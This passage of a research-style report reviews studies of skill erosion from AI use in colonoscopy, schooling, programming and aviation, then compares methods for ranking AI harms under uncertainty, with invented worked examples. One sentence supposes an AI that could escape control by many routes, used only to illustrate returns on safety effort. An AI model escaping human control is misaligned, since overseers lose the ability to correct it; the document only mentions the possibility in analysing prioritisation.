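A meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomized trials with 36,201 cases, according to HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024). Inside Precision Medicine reports that the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it, so *g* is eight points. The break-even share is then 6 ÷ (6 + 8), or 43%.

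If the hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies and uses AI in 500, doctors find growths in 40 more patients with it and 30 fewer without it, for a net gain of 10. If it uses AI in only 400, they find growths in 32 more and 36 fewer, for a net loss of four. The Polish estimate of how much detection without AI falls is imprecise. If the fall were 1.6 points, the hospital would need to use AI in 17% of colonoscopies to break even, and if it were 10.5 points, it would need to use AI in 57%.

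The calculation assumes that detection with AI stays eight points above the old level even as the doctors' unaided skill falls. That is plausible if the AI finds growths regardless of what the doctor does, but the doctor still has to steer the camera and decide whether a marked area is a growth. The AI might instead add eight points to the doctors' reduced level, which would leave detection with AI only two points above the old level.

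| What happens when the AI is on | Change from the old level | Share of examinations that need AI |
|---|---|---|
| The full gain in the meta-analysis persists | +8 points | More than 43% |
| The gain comes on top of the reduced skill | +2 points | More than 75% |
| Detection matches the Polish clinics' results with AI | −3 points | No share is enough |

The last row uses the Polish doctors' 25.3% detection rate with AI on, which was lower than their 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be chance, and the explanations about different patients apply here too. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that the randomized trials may overstate the gain from AI. If doctors in a trial's comparison group had already lost skill by using AI on other days, part of the eight-point gain comes from that loss.

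The gain also depends on who is using the AI. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found a gain of 6.9 points across five trials, which would put the threshold at 47%. But heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a German trial in which ten doctors who had each performed over 10,000 colonoscopies got no measurable benefit. In Taiwan, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain in only one exploratory subgroup. Because doctors like these gain little from the AI, even a small loss of unaided skill would leave their patients worse off.

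The best check on the net effect is a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, reported by Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 comparison facilities. Because the study compared whole facilities, its results should already include any loss in examinations done without AI. In this health system, AI has probably helped more than it has harmed so far.

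Detecting more adenomas may not prevent many more cancers. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas detected, the kind most likely to become cancer, didn't fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports pooled results in which AI raised detection of advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The gain and the loss in detection may therefore both mostly involve growths that would have stayed harmless.

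### Experiments with students, programmers and consultants

Randomized experiments are better at showing cause and effect, but most last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. One group solved problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, and a control group worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

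| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The rule removed 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

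How people used the chatbot seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

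These results show that people do worse right after losing access to a chatbot, but not that they forgot how to add fractions. The control group had just done 10 minutes of practice that the AI group missed, and some of the AI group may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. Nobody tested the participants again the next day.

Programmers show a similar pattern on a more realistic task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

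Shen and Tamkin also watched how people worked. Those who asked the AI about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, typically scored 65% or more. Those who let it write or debug everything scored below 40%. Some of these subgroups had only two or three people, but the pattern is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found.

The best evidence from schools comes from Bastani and colleagues, who studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and a control group with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than the control group, though they didn't think they had learned less. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%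 and left exam scores about the same as the control group's. Because the researchers assigned the versions, the students' motivation can't explain the difference between the two.

Wiles and colleagues, who ran the trial with consultants, describe AI as an "exoskeleton". Consultants who had never been data scientists could do some of a data scientist's work with it, but the ability mostly disappeared when they lost access. They had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, which matters less for a consultant who needs some code once than for someone training to be a data scientist.

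Two kinds of evidence that are often in the news deserve less weight. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which ChatGPT users had to write without it. People who do less of the writing would probably show less brain activity whether or not they could still write well alone. The surveys by Gerlich and by Lee and colleagues mostly recorded what people said about their own thinking, and can't show whether AI changed it.

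### When people learned more with AI

AI can also teach. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class, in random order. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through each problem one step at a time, using solutions the teachers had written. The researchers tested the students right after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

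A World Bank team led by De Simone offered students in Nigeria six weeks of after-school lessons in which they used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up about 12 places in a group of 100. The comparison students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the extra teaching time.

Making a guess before seeing an AI's answer, as many people suggest, may not be enough for users to learn if the right answer always follows. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people chose the healthier of several meals. When the AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people chose better but learned nothing. They also learned nothing when they chose first and saw the AI's advice afterward. They learned only when the AI explained the relevant facts and left the choice to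 them.

Professional Go players have had superhuman AI for longer than most people have had chatbots. Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of players' decisions barely changed for decades, then improved markedly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players also tried more new moves. The researchers used another AI to judge the moves, so some of the improvement may come from players memorizing openings that AI rates highly.

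The Go players studied with AI but had to play their matches without it, so they had a strong reason to understand its moves, and every match tested whether they did. An office worker who uses AI for every report doesn't have that incentive and isn't tested on working without it.

Whether people gain or lose skill depends mostly on whether they still do the part of the task that builds it. In Liu's study, participants who used hints still solved the fractions themselves, and the better performers in Shen and Tamkin's study still had to understand the code. A student who copies an answer skips the step that would have taught her something. This difference explains the results better than the amount of AI use does, and it suggests that teachers and employers can prevent much of the harm without banning AI. But expectations should be modest, because the hints in the Turkish study prevented the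 loss without improving exam scores.

The explanation fits colonoscopy less well, because the AI points directly at growths, much as a chatbot gives answers, yet the Japanese doctors didn't get worse. They may have kept searching for growths themselves because they often worked in rooms without AI. But the Polish doctors also worked both with and without AI, so this can't be the only reason.

### Whether lost skills come back

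There seems to be no published study in which people lost a skill to AI, practiced it again and then took another test. The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest, but it doesn't show that the doctors had lost any skill.

Barcaui (2025) had 120 Brazilian university students study a topic with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Among the 85 who took it, those who had used ChatGPT averaged about 57%, compared with 68% for those who hadn't. The gap hadn't closed on its own by then. But the ChatGPT users had learned less in the first place, rather than losing a skill they already had, and the trial didn't test how quickly they could catch up.

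Older research on forgetting suggests that people who lose a skill may relearn it faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables and found that he could relearn a list in less time than it had first taken him, even when he could barely recall it. Researchers have since found a similar effect with many other tasks. An accountant who has stopped adding up columns by hand should therefore need less practice than a beginner.

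Skills fade considerably without practice. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 studies and found that people who hadn't used a skill for more than a year performed 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had at the end of their training. Someone who was average when training ended would now perform worse than about nine in ten people who had just completed it. Mental skills faded more than physical ones. Most of these people had learned the skill only recently, so the figure probably overstates how much an expert with 20 years' experience would lose.

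### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have used autopilots and flight computers for decades, so studying them can show how long-term automation affects expert skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots could still control the plane and read its instruments well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were without a moving map, working out what to do next and noticing when an instrument had failed. Those who said their minds often wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

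Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) found that manual control can fade too. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing by hand with only basic instruments. Pilots who had flown by hand more in recent months were more accurate, and recent practice mattered more than how long ago they had finished flight school. Long-haul captains, who get few chances to land a plane, did worst despite having the most experience.

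These results are compatible because keeping a 747 roughly on course is a less demanding test than following a precise path to the runway. A pilot can pass the first after losing some of the accuracy that the second requires. However, both studies compared different pilots at one time instead of following the same pilots as they lost practice, and the long-haul captains were also older.

The evidence that practice restores these skills is less direct. If recent practice explains why some pilots fly better, more practice should help the others, but the kind of practice matters. In another study by Casner and colleagues (2013), 18 airline pilots handled emergencies well when they occurred exactly as in routine training, but much less well when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) gave 20 pilots the same amount of simulator practice, but made it varied and unpredictable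 for half. That half did better in a later surprise test.

Such surprises are rare but can be deadly. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the plane into a stall, didn't recognize it, and crashed four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They may therefore never have learned the skill, rather than losing it by relying on the autopilot.

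Pilots' mental skills faded more than their manual ones. This is the most worrying result for AI because chatbots mostly take over mental work, such as planning, diagnosing faults or interpreting documents. A surgeon who uses AI to decide where to cut may keep steady hands for years but get worse at making that decision.

No long-term record of this kind exists for chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so students who began a four-year medical degree that autumn have only just graduated. Nobody knows how well they will diagnose patients without AI in ten years, or how children who have always had a chatbot will write as adults. The three-year Japanese study is long for this research, but it covers one visual task at one hospital.

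Aviation has better evidence on skill loss partly because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, where an instructor can switch the automation off. If hospitals, law firms and software companies began similar tests now, they would have a baseline for measuring any later loss. They can't reconstruct that baseline once everyone has used AI for years.

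## How to rank harms when probabilities and values are uncertain

If a hospital starts testing this year how well its doctors work without AI, it won't know for a decade how much skill they lose. The probability of an AI catastrophe may never be measurable. Foundations and regulators still have to spend this year's budgets, so they need a way to rank the four harms with the numbers they have.

### Where the views part

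The ranking depends largely on how much weight is given to unlikely but extreme outcomes. Someone who multiplies each loss by its probability will often rank catastrophe first, even if its probability is only 1%. Someone who plans for the most likely future, or who distrusts small probabilities that nobody can measure, will usually rank bias or misinformation first.

Most people give permanent harms extra weight, but they disagree about which harms are permanent. Extinction is permanent. A false belief can usually be corrected, although a vote cast because of it may have permanent effects. Nobody knows yet whether skill erosion can be reversed.

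Anyone ranking the harms also has to compare deaths with violated rights and lost abilities, and no measurement can determine how much weight each should get. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their severity scale, which puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, though they note that the equivalent might be closer to 100 million.

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which harms effort can reduce. A donor may regard extinction as by far the worst outcome but still give her money to bias audits because she can check whether they worked.

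Evidence can settle some of these disagreements better than others. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied rarely split over values when they argued about extinction, but values and definitions mattered much more when they discussed AI's effect on human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion service, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman can accept those measurements and still question whether feeling less lonely with an artificial partner is what people want from company. Skill erosion may divide people in the same way, since two people can agree that students write worse without a chatbot but disagree about whether that matters.

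### Why a likelihood-by-severity grid can mislead

Many organizations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a color, from green for low risk to red for high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that safety standards define the level of risk as some combination of the two, but that there is little or no historical data for rare and extreme AI harms. Organizations may have to ask experts instead, and the limits of doing so for advanced AI remain underexplored.

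Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when their true sizes are known. Suppose a company calls a risk "likely" if its chance is above 50% and "severe" if the loss would exceed $500,000. It rates a risk high if both labels apply, medium if only one does, and low if neither does. A flood with a 15% chance of costing $600,000 gets a medium rating because it is severe, while a burglary with a 35% chance of costing $400,000 gets a low rating. But the burglary's expected loss is $140,000, and the flood's is only $90,000.

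The grid works worst when the more severe risks are less likely. For each of the company's two risks, the probability and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. Among all risks that fit this pattern, every medium-rated risk has a smaller expected loss than every low-rated one, so the company would do better by tossing a coin than by following the ratings. The four AI harms have a similar pattern, because the most severe is also the least likely.

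*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post from Eight to Late, explains that risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, since a larger loss can make up for a smaller chance. The grid's cells have straight edges, so they can't follow the curve. Cox proved that a three-by-three grid can meet a few basic standards of consistency, such as every red risk being larger than every green one, only if the whole row for the lowest likelihood is green. If the rows are of equal size, that row covers any chance up to one in three, so a 30% chance of human extinction would get the lowest rating.

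A common remedy is to make each step on the scales ten times the one before. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested this on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. The worse infections were much rarer, as in Cox's problem case, but the grid still put the real infections in a sensible order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while no infection rated low scored above 3. The researchers found a misordering only after adding invented infections that fitted the pattern in the real data.

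So Cox's worst case can happen but may be uncommon. More often, one color covers very different risks. The infections rated low had scores from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. On many grids, a rare catastrophe and a common, moderate harm such as misinformation would both be yellow, so a funder couldn't tell from the color which is larger.

### Why the next unit of effort should guide spending

Cox also warns that money can't be divided well according to the grid's colors, partly because the grid doesn't show the cost of reducing each risk. Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would leave out that cost.

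Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, chooses causes according to their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours defines these criteria so that multiplying them gives the good done by one more dollar. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents.

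The two problems in this table are invented.

| | Small, neglected problem | Large, crowded problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of it | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by 10% more money | 1% | 1% |
| Current yearly spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 100 | 10 |

The crowded problem is ten times as large, but the extra million does ten times as much good on the neglected one.

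Neglectedness is only a rough guide, because people may be ignoring a problem that nobody can solve. If a funder already knows what an extra dollar would achieve, giving extra credit for neglectedness would count the same advantage twice.

The essay *against neglectedness* adds that progress on some problems is worth little until the work is nearly complete. If an AI could escape control in 100 ways, blocking 99 of them might achieve almost nothing. A bias audit, by contrast, can help the applicants at one company even if nobody audits the others. For problems like preventing an escape, the essay recommends using the average value of each percentage point of progress instead of the value of the next point.

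### A worked ranking

A simple formula can combine the size of a harm with what effort achieves:

**Value of one unit of effort = P × L × r**

P is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of that loss that one unit of effort (say, $100 million) removes. A loss of 1 stands for any harm as bad as 1,000 deaths, so the catastrophe in the example is as bad as 50 million deaths. All the inputs are invented to show how such a calculation behaves.

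| Harm | P | L | r | Median value | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.1% to 10% | 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Bias | 100% | 10 to 50 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Misinformation | 100% | 10 to 100 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Skill erosion | 50% | 5 to 100 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Skill erosion with a higher upper limit | 50% | 5 to 1,000 | 2% | 0.71 | 1.88 |

The ranges are "log-uniform", which means that intervals spanning the same multiple are equally likely, so the chance of catastrophe is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. This suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how large a number is. The median is the square root of the lowest value times the highest, which for catastrophe is 1%. The mean is the difference between the highest and lowest values divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, which for catastrophe is about 2.15%.

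Catastrophe ranks far ahead on total harm, with a median expected loss (P × L) of 500, compared with 22 for bias. But one unit of effort removes a share of the harm from bias 30 times as large as the share it removes from catastrophe, so bias ranks first by harm removed per unit of effort when the median estimates are used.

Catastrophe overtakes bias when harms are ranked by their means, because its range is lopsided. Effort on catastrophe is worth between 0.05 and 0.5 if its probability is below 1%, but can be worth as much as 5 if the probability is higher. With values picked at random from the ranges, effort on catastrophe is worth more than effort on bias only 44% of the time. But it can be worth as much as 4.7 more, and it is never worth more than 1.45 less.

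Anyone who wants to prevent the most harm on average should use the means. With this much uncertainty about the probability, that means treating it as 2.15%, because the high possibilities add more expected harm than the low ones take away. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, which is the hardest part to justify. If the upper limit for catastrophe were 3% instead of 10%, its mean value would fall to 0.43 and bias would rank first again.

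The last row raises the upper limit on the loss from skill erosion, as people who link it to catastrophe would, and leaves the lower limit at 5. Skill erosion goes from last place to first on both measures, without any new evidence about doctors or students. The median roughly triples because raising the upper limit also raises the middle of the range. The mean rises almost sixfold because the largest losses contribute most to it.

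This change is questionable because the example may now count the same deaths twice, under both catastrophe and skill erosion. It also assumes that a unit of effort removes 2% of the larger loss. That might be true of training for people who supervise powerful AI, but not of most other work on skills.

The example also treats r as a known number, although for catastrophe it may be the least certain input. If one unit of effort removed 0.01% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the mean value would be 0.11 and catastrophe would rank last. If it removed 1%, the mean value would be almost 11, far above the other harms. The Delphi panel's ratings can't narrow the range for r, because nobody asked the panel how tractable each risk is.

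### Expected value and tiny probabilities

Choosing the highest mean is called maximizing expected value. In the example, it puts catastrophe first, then bias, misinformation and skill erosion. The usual objection is that it lets tiny chances of vast losses dominate every decision. Bostrom illustrated this with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous magical reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

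Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by showing what follows from rejecting it. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving 100,000 seems better still, and so on, with each step reducing the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplying the lives by ten. After 2,000 steps the chance is only about one in 500 million. Anyone who refuses the final gamble but accepts that a chain of improvements leads to an improvement has to reject one of the steps and say that, at some point, no number of lives saved can make up for a slightly lower chance.

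Wilkinson's argument is strong, but many people would still keep the wallet. They may reasonably doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful probability to the mugger's story.

The dispute matters less for AI catastrophe than it might seem. In the example, the chance that one unit of effort prevents the catastrophe is 2.15% × 0.1%, or about 1 in 47,000. People fasten their seat belts on drives with a much lower chance of killing them. The objection is much more serious for arguments that depend on trillions of future lives and on reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

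### Rules that don't need a single probability

Someone who can't put a probability on catastrophe can use minimax regret instead. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have. The person lists the possible situations, finds the worst regret for each choice, and picks the choice whose worst regret is smallest. The table uses the two ends of the range for catastrophe and the median values for the other harms.

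| Where the effort goes | Regret if the chance of catastrophe is 10% | Regret if it is 0.1% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Bias | 4.33 | 0 | 4.33 |
| Misinformation | 4.68 | 0.35 | 4.68 |
| Skill erosion | 4.78 | 0.45 | 4.78 |

Catastrophe comes first because neglecting it could be a much bigger mistake than working on it needlessly. But under this rule, whoever lists the situations can strongly influence the ranking. If they added one in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the loss from skill erosion is 1,000, effort on skill erosion would be worth 10 in that situation, and the worst regret from choosing catastrophe would rise to 9.95. The worst regret from choosing skill erosion would stay at 4.78, which would now be the smallest, so skill erosion would come first.

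Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term planning, is a way to find a choice that does acceptably well across many possible futures. If "acceptable" means a value of at least 0.3, effort on bias passes in every case, effort on catastrophe in 61%, on misinformation in 52% and on skill erosion in 40%. Bias therefore comes first, which will appeal to a regulator who has to show results every year. But a planner who defines an acceptable future as one in which humanity survives would start with catastrophe. Planners also study the futures in which their choice fails and try to improve that choice, which is often more useful than the ranking.

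The precautionary principle is widely used in environmental law. In its moderate form, it means that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle puts catastrophe first and also supports protecting a skill whose last teachers are about to retire, but it gives no clear order for the remaining harms.

The problem with stricter versions, which require proof of safety first, is that precautions carry risks too. A hospital that banned AI from colonoscopies to protect its doctors' skills might miss growths the AI would have found.

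### When to measure before acting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that a favorable expected value is not enough to justify such a decision if better information is on its way, because keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call "option value".

A medical school could face this problem when deciding whether to close a course on reading scans without AI. Closing it would save $3 million over several years. The school thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will prove unreliable, in which case the lack of skill among the school's graduates would do $8 million of harm. On average, closing the course would cost $2.4 million and save $3 million, for a net gain of $600,000.

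If the school waits a year, it will know whether the AI is reliable, but it will lose $500,000 of the savings. It then has a 70% chance of closing the course and saving $2.5 million, and a 30% chance of keeping the course and saving nothing. The average gain is $1.75 million, nearly three times the gain from closing the course now. Waiting is better because the teachers would leave if the course closed. If the school could rehire them at any time at no cost, it could close the course now and reopen it if necessary.

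Option value is also a reason to prevent extinction, which would leave no options. But option value counts against remedies that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on AI tutors.

Learning more about a harm often costs much less than remedying it. Suppose a government is considering a $100 million program of AI-free practice for workers. There is an 80% chance that skill erosion is mild, in which case the program would prevent $50 million of harm, and a 20% chance that it is severe, in which case the program would prevent $400 million. On average the program would prevent $120 million of harm, so starting it now has an expected net gain of $20 million.

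A $5 million testing scheme could show within a year which case is true. Skill erosion is slow, so suppose the delay reduces the program's benefit by only a tenth. After the tests, the government would run the program only if the harm was severe, spending $100 million to prevent $360 million of harm. The chance of severe harm is 20%, so the average gain is $52 million, or $47 million after paying for the tests. That is more than twice the gain from starting now.

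The result reverses when harm accumulates quickly. If a year's delay lost three-quarters of the benefit, as it might with an epidemic, the late program would prevent only $100 million of harm and barely cover its cost. The government should then act without waiting for the tests.

Measuring a slow harm can therefore be urgent even when fixing it isn't. This is especially true of skill erosion, because later measurements need a baseline. But the results have to be able to change a decision. A test of how well junior lawyers read contracts without AI could change how firms train them, but another poll showing that people are worried probably wouldn't.

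### When people disagree about values

Tests can't show how many wrongful job rejections are as bad as one death. Philosophers call uncertainty about such questions moral uncertainty. One proposal is to treat it like uncertainty about facts. A funder gives each moral view a probability, works out how good each option is on each view, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities.

Here are invented values for a funder who is torn between two views.

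| Value of one unit of effort on | If only deaths count | If rights count heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 3 |

If the funder is 60% confident that only deaths count, effort on bias is worth 1.26 on average, so the whole budget goes to bias. At 70% confidence the average falls to 0.97 and the whole budget goes to catastrophe, so a small change in confidence can move all the money. The method also assumes that both views measure value in the same units, which is hard to defend. A view on which the stakes are enormous could dominate the average even if the funder thinks it is probably wrong, which is Pascal's mugging again.

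The alternative is to give each view a share of the budget. Coefficient Giving calls this "worldview diversification", and a newsletter by Klemin lists it among the "concepts essential to our grantmaking". The funder in the example could spend 60% on the priorities of the first view and 40% on those of the second. A small change in confidence would then move only a little money, and neither view's priorities would lose all their funding.

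Splitting the money has drawbacks too. Under any single way of adding up the values, some of the money goes to projects that look second-best. The shares also depend on how the funder counts the views. If the funder split "rights count heavily" into two views, one about race and one about disability, together they might get more than 40%.

A less controversial reason to split a large budget is that effort usually has diminishing returns, which matters even if everyone shares the same values. As an example, we can take the mean values from the worked ranking, with the lower limit for skill erosion's largest loss, and assume that the second unit spent on any harm is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best way to spend ten units is then five on catastrophe, three on bias, and one each on misinformation and skill erosion. The total value is about 4.5, compared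 with 3.1 if catastrophe gets all ten. Even skill erosion, which ranks last, should get its first unit before catastrophe gets its fourth.

A strict order makes more sense for a small donor, because $1,000 won't noticeably reduce the value of the next dollar anywhere. It can also be right when returns increase at first. If a laboratory needs $20 million to open, it achieves nothing with $5 million, so splitting $20 million among four such laboratories would waste it all.

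### How public bodies have ranked unlike risks

Government agencies had to compare very different harms long before modern AI. In 1986 and 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern, who directed policy analysis at the agency, describes the process in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). About 75 managers and experts worked for nine months in four groups. One group ranked the problems by cancer risk, one by other health risks, one by damage to nature, and one by economic or similar losses such as reduced visibility. They never combined the four lists.

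No problem ranked near the top of all four lists. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas, ranked high on the two health lists and low on the other two, while global warming ranked low on the health lists and high on the others. Keeping the lists separate showed these differences, which an average would have hidden. Comparing deaths with lost abilities raises a similar problem.

The groups also had to guess a lot. They had fairly good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. The 30 could have been a small part of the problem, or most of it if the EPA had studied the worst ones first. People who use AI incident reports likewise don't know how much of the total harm goes unreported. Many of the scientists found this guesswork disturbing at first, but by the end they were confident in their rankings. Their confidence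 may have come partly from working together for nine months, so it is weak evidence that the rankings were right.

The rankings didn't match the EPA's priorities. The agency put little effort into indoor air pollution and global warming, which posed relatively high risks, and a lot into hazardous waste sites, which posed medium or low risks. Its priorities were closer to public opinion, which put chemical waste near the top and global warming near the bottom. The experts took global warming, a slow harm, more seriously than the public did. Skill erosion is also slow, but there the experts are the ones who rank it low.

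A mismatch between risk and spending isn't always a mistake. Morgenstern points out that some risks, such as water pollution from industry, were low because the EPA had spent so much on controlling them. Cutting that spending could have brought the pollution back. The groups also deliberately ignored how easily each risk could be reduced, partly to make the project less threatening to the staff taking part. As a result, the rankings couldn't show where more money would help. Morgenstern still favored spending more on risks that were high and neglected, because he expected the first measures against them to be the most cost-effective.

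The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, went further in *Reducing Risk* (1990). It urged the agency to act on "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is close to asking what the next unit of effort would achieve. The board wanted the duration of a harm to count heavily, and it thought values always would and should influence such rankings. It also criticized the list of 31 problems for mixing pollutants (such as those in drinking water), sources of pollution (such as oil spills) and the people exposed (such as workers).

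States and cities copied the method. In *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, Konisky (2001) counted more than 40 such projects and found that no two used exactly the same list of problems. *Unfinished Business* divided outdoor air pollution into three problems, while Vermont treated it as one. Konisky concluded that seemingly minor choices like this could profoundly change the results.

He also notes that *Unfinished Business* didn't immediately change how the EPA spent its money. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, about a dozen environmental laws with different standards left the EPA little freedom to set priorities by risk. An AI regulator whose duties come from separate laws on hiring, elections and dangerous models would have the same problem.

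*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University to make such rankings more consistent. The researchers observed that earlier projects had described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. In their method, participants read short summaries that describe every risk under the same headings, such as average deaths a year, the worst possible event and scientific uncertainty. Each person ranks the risks alone and then ranks the headings by importance. The organizers use the ranking of headings to calculate a second ranking of the risks, and participants consider why it differs from their own. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, each person makes a private ranking, which can differ from the group's.

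In an early test, 218 risk managers used the method to rank dangers to students at an imaginary middle school, and different groups produced similar rankings. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security later used an extended version to compare threats crossing the country's borders, from terrorism to invasive species.

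In 2012, 26 members of the public used the method to rank ten dangers to the United States in three workshops lasting five to six hours each. Agreement increased in every group, and most participants ended up more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism. Some of the agreement could have come from social pressure, although participants said they felt free to disagree. The sample was too small to represent the country.

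The three groups clearly failed to agree on only one danger, a terrorist nuclear explosion, which they ranked first, third and sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely it was. Some pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others argued that weaponry has advanced throughout history and that such an attack was inevitable in the long run.

Nobody seems to have used this method to rank the four AI harms. It would fill two gaps in the Delphi study if the summaries included lost abilities and an estimate of what an extra $100 million would achieve. Discussion might bring people closer to agreement on how to weigh a lost skill against a lost job. They would probably still disagree about an AI catastrophe because, like nuclear terrorism, it has never happened.
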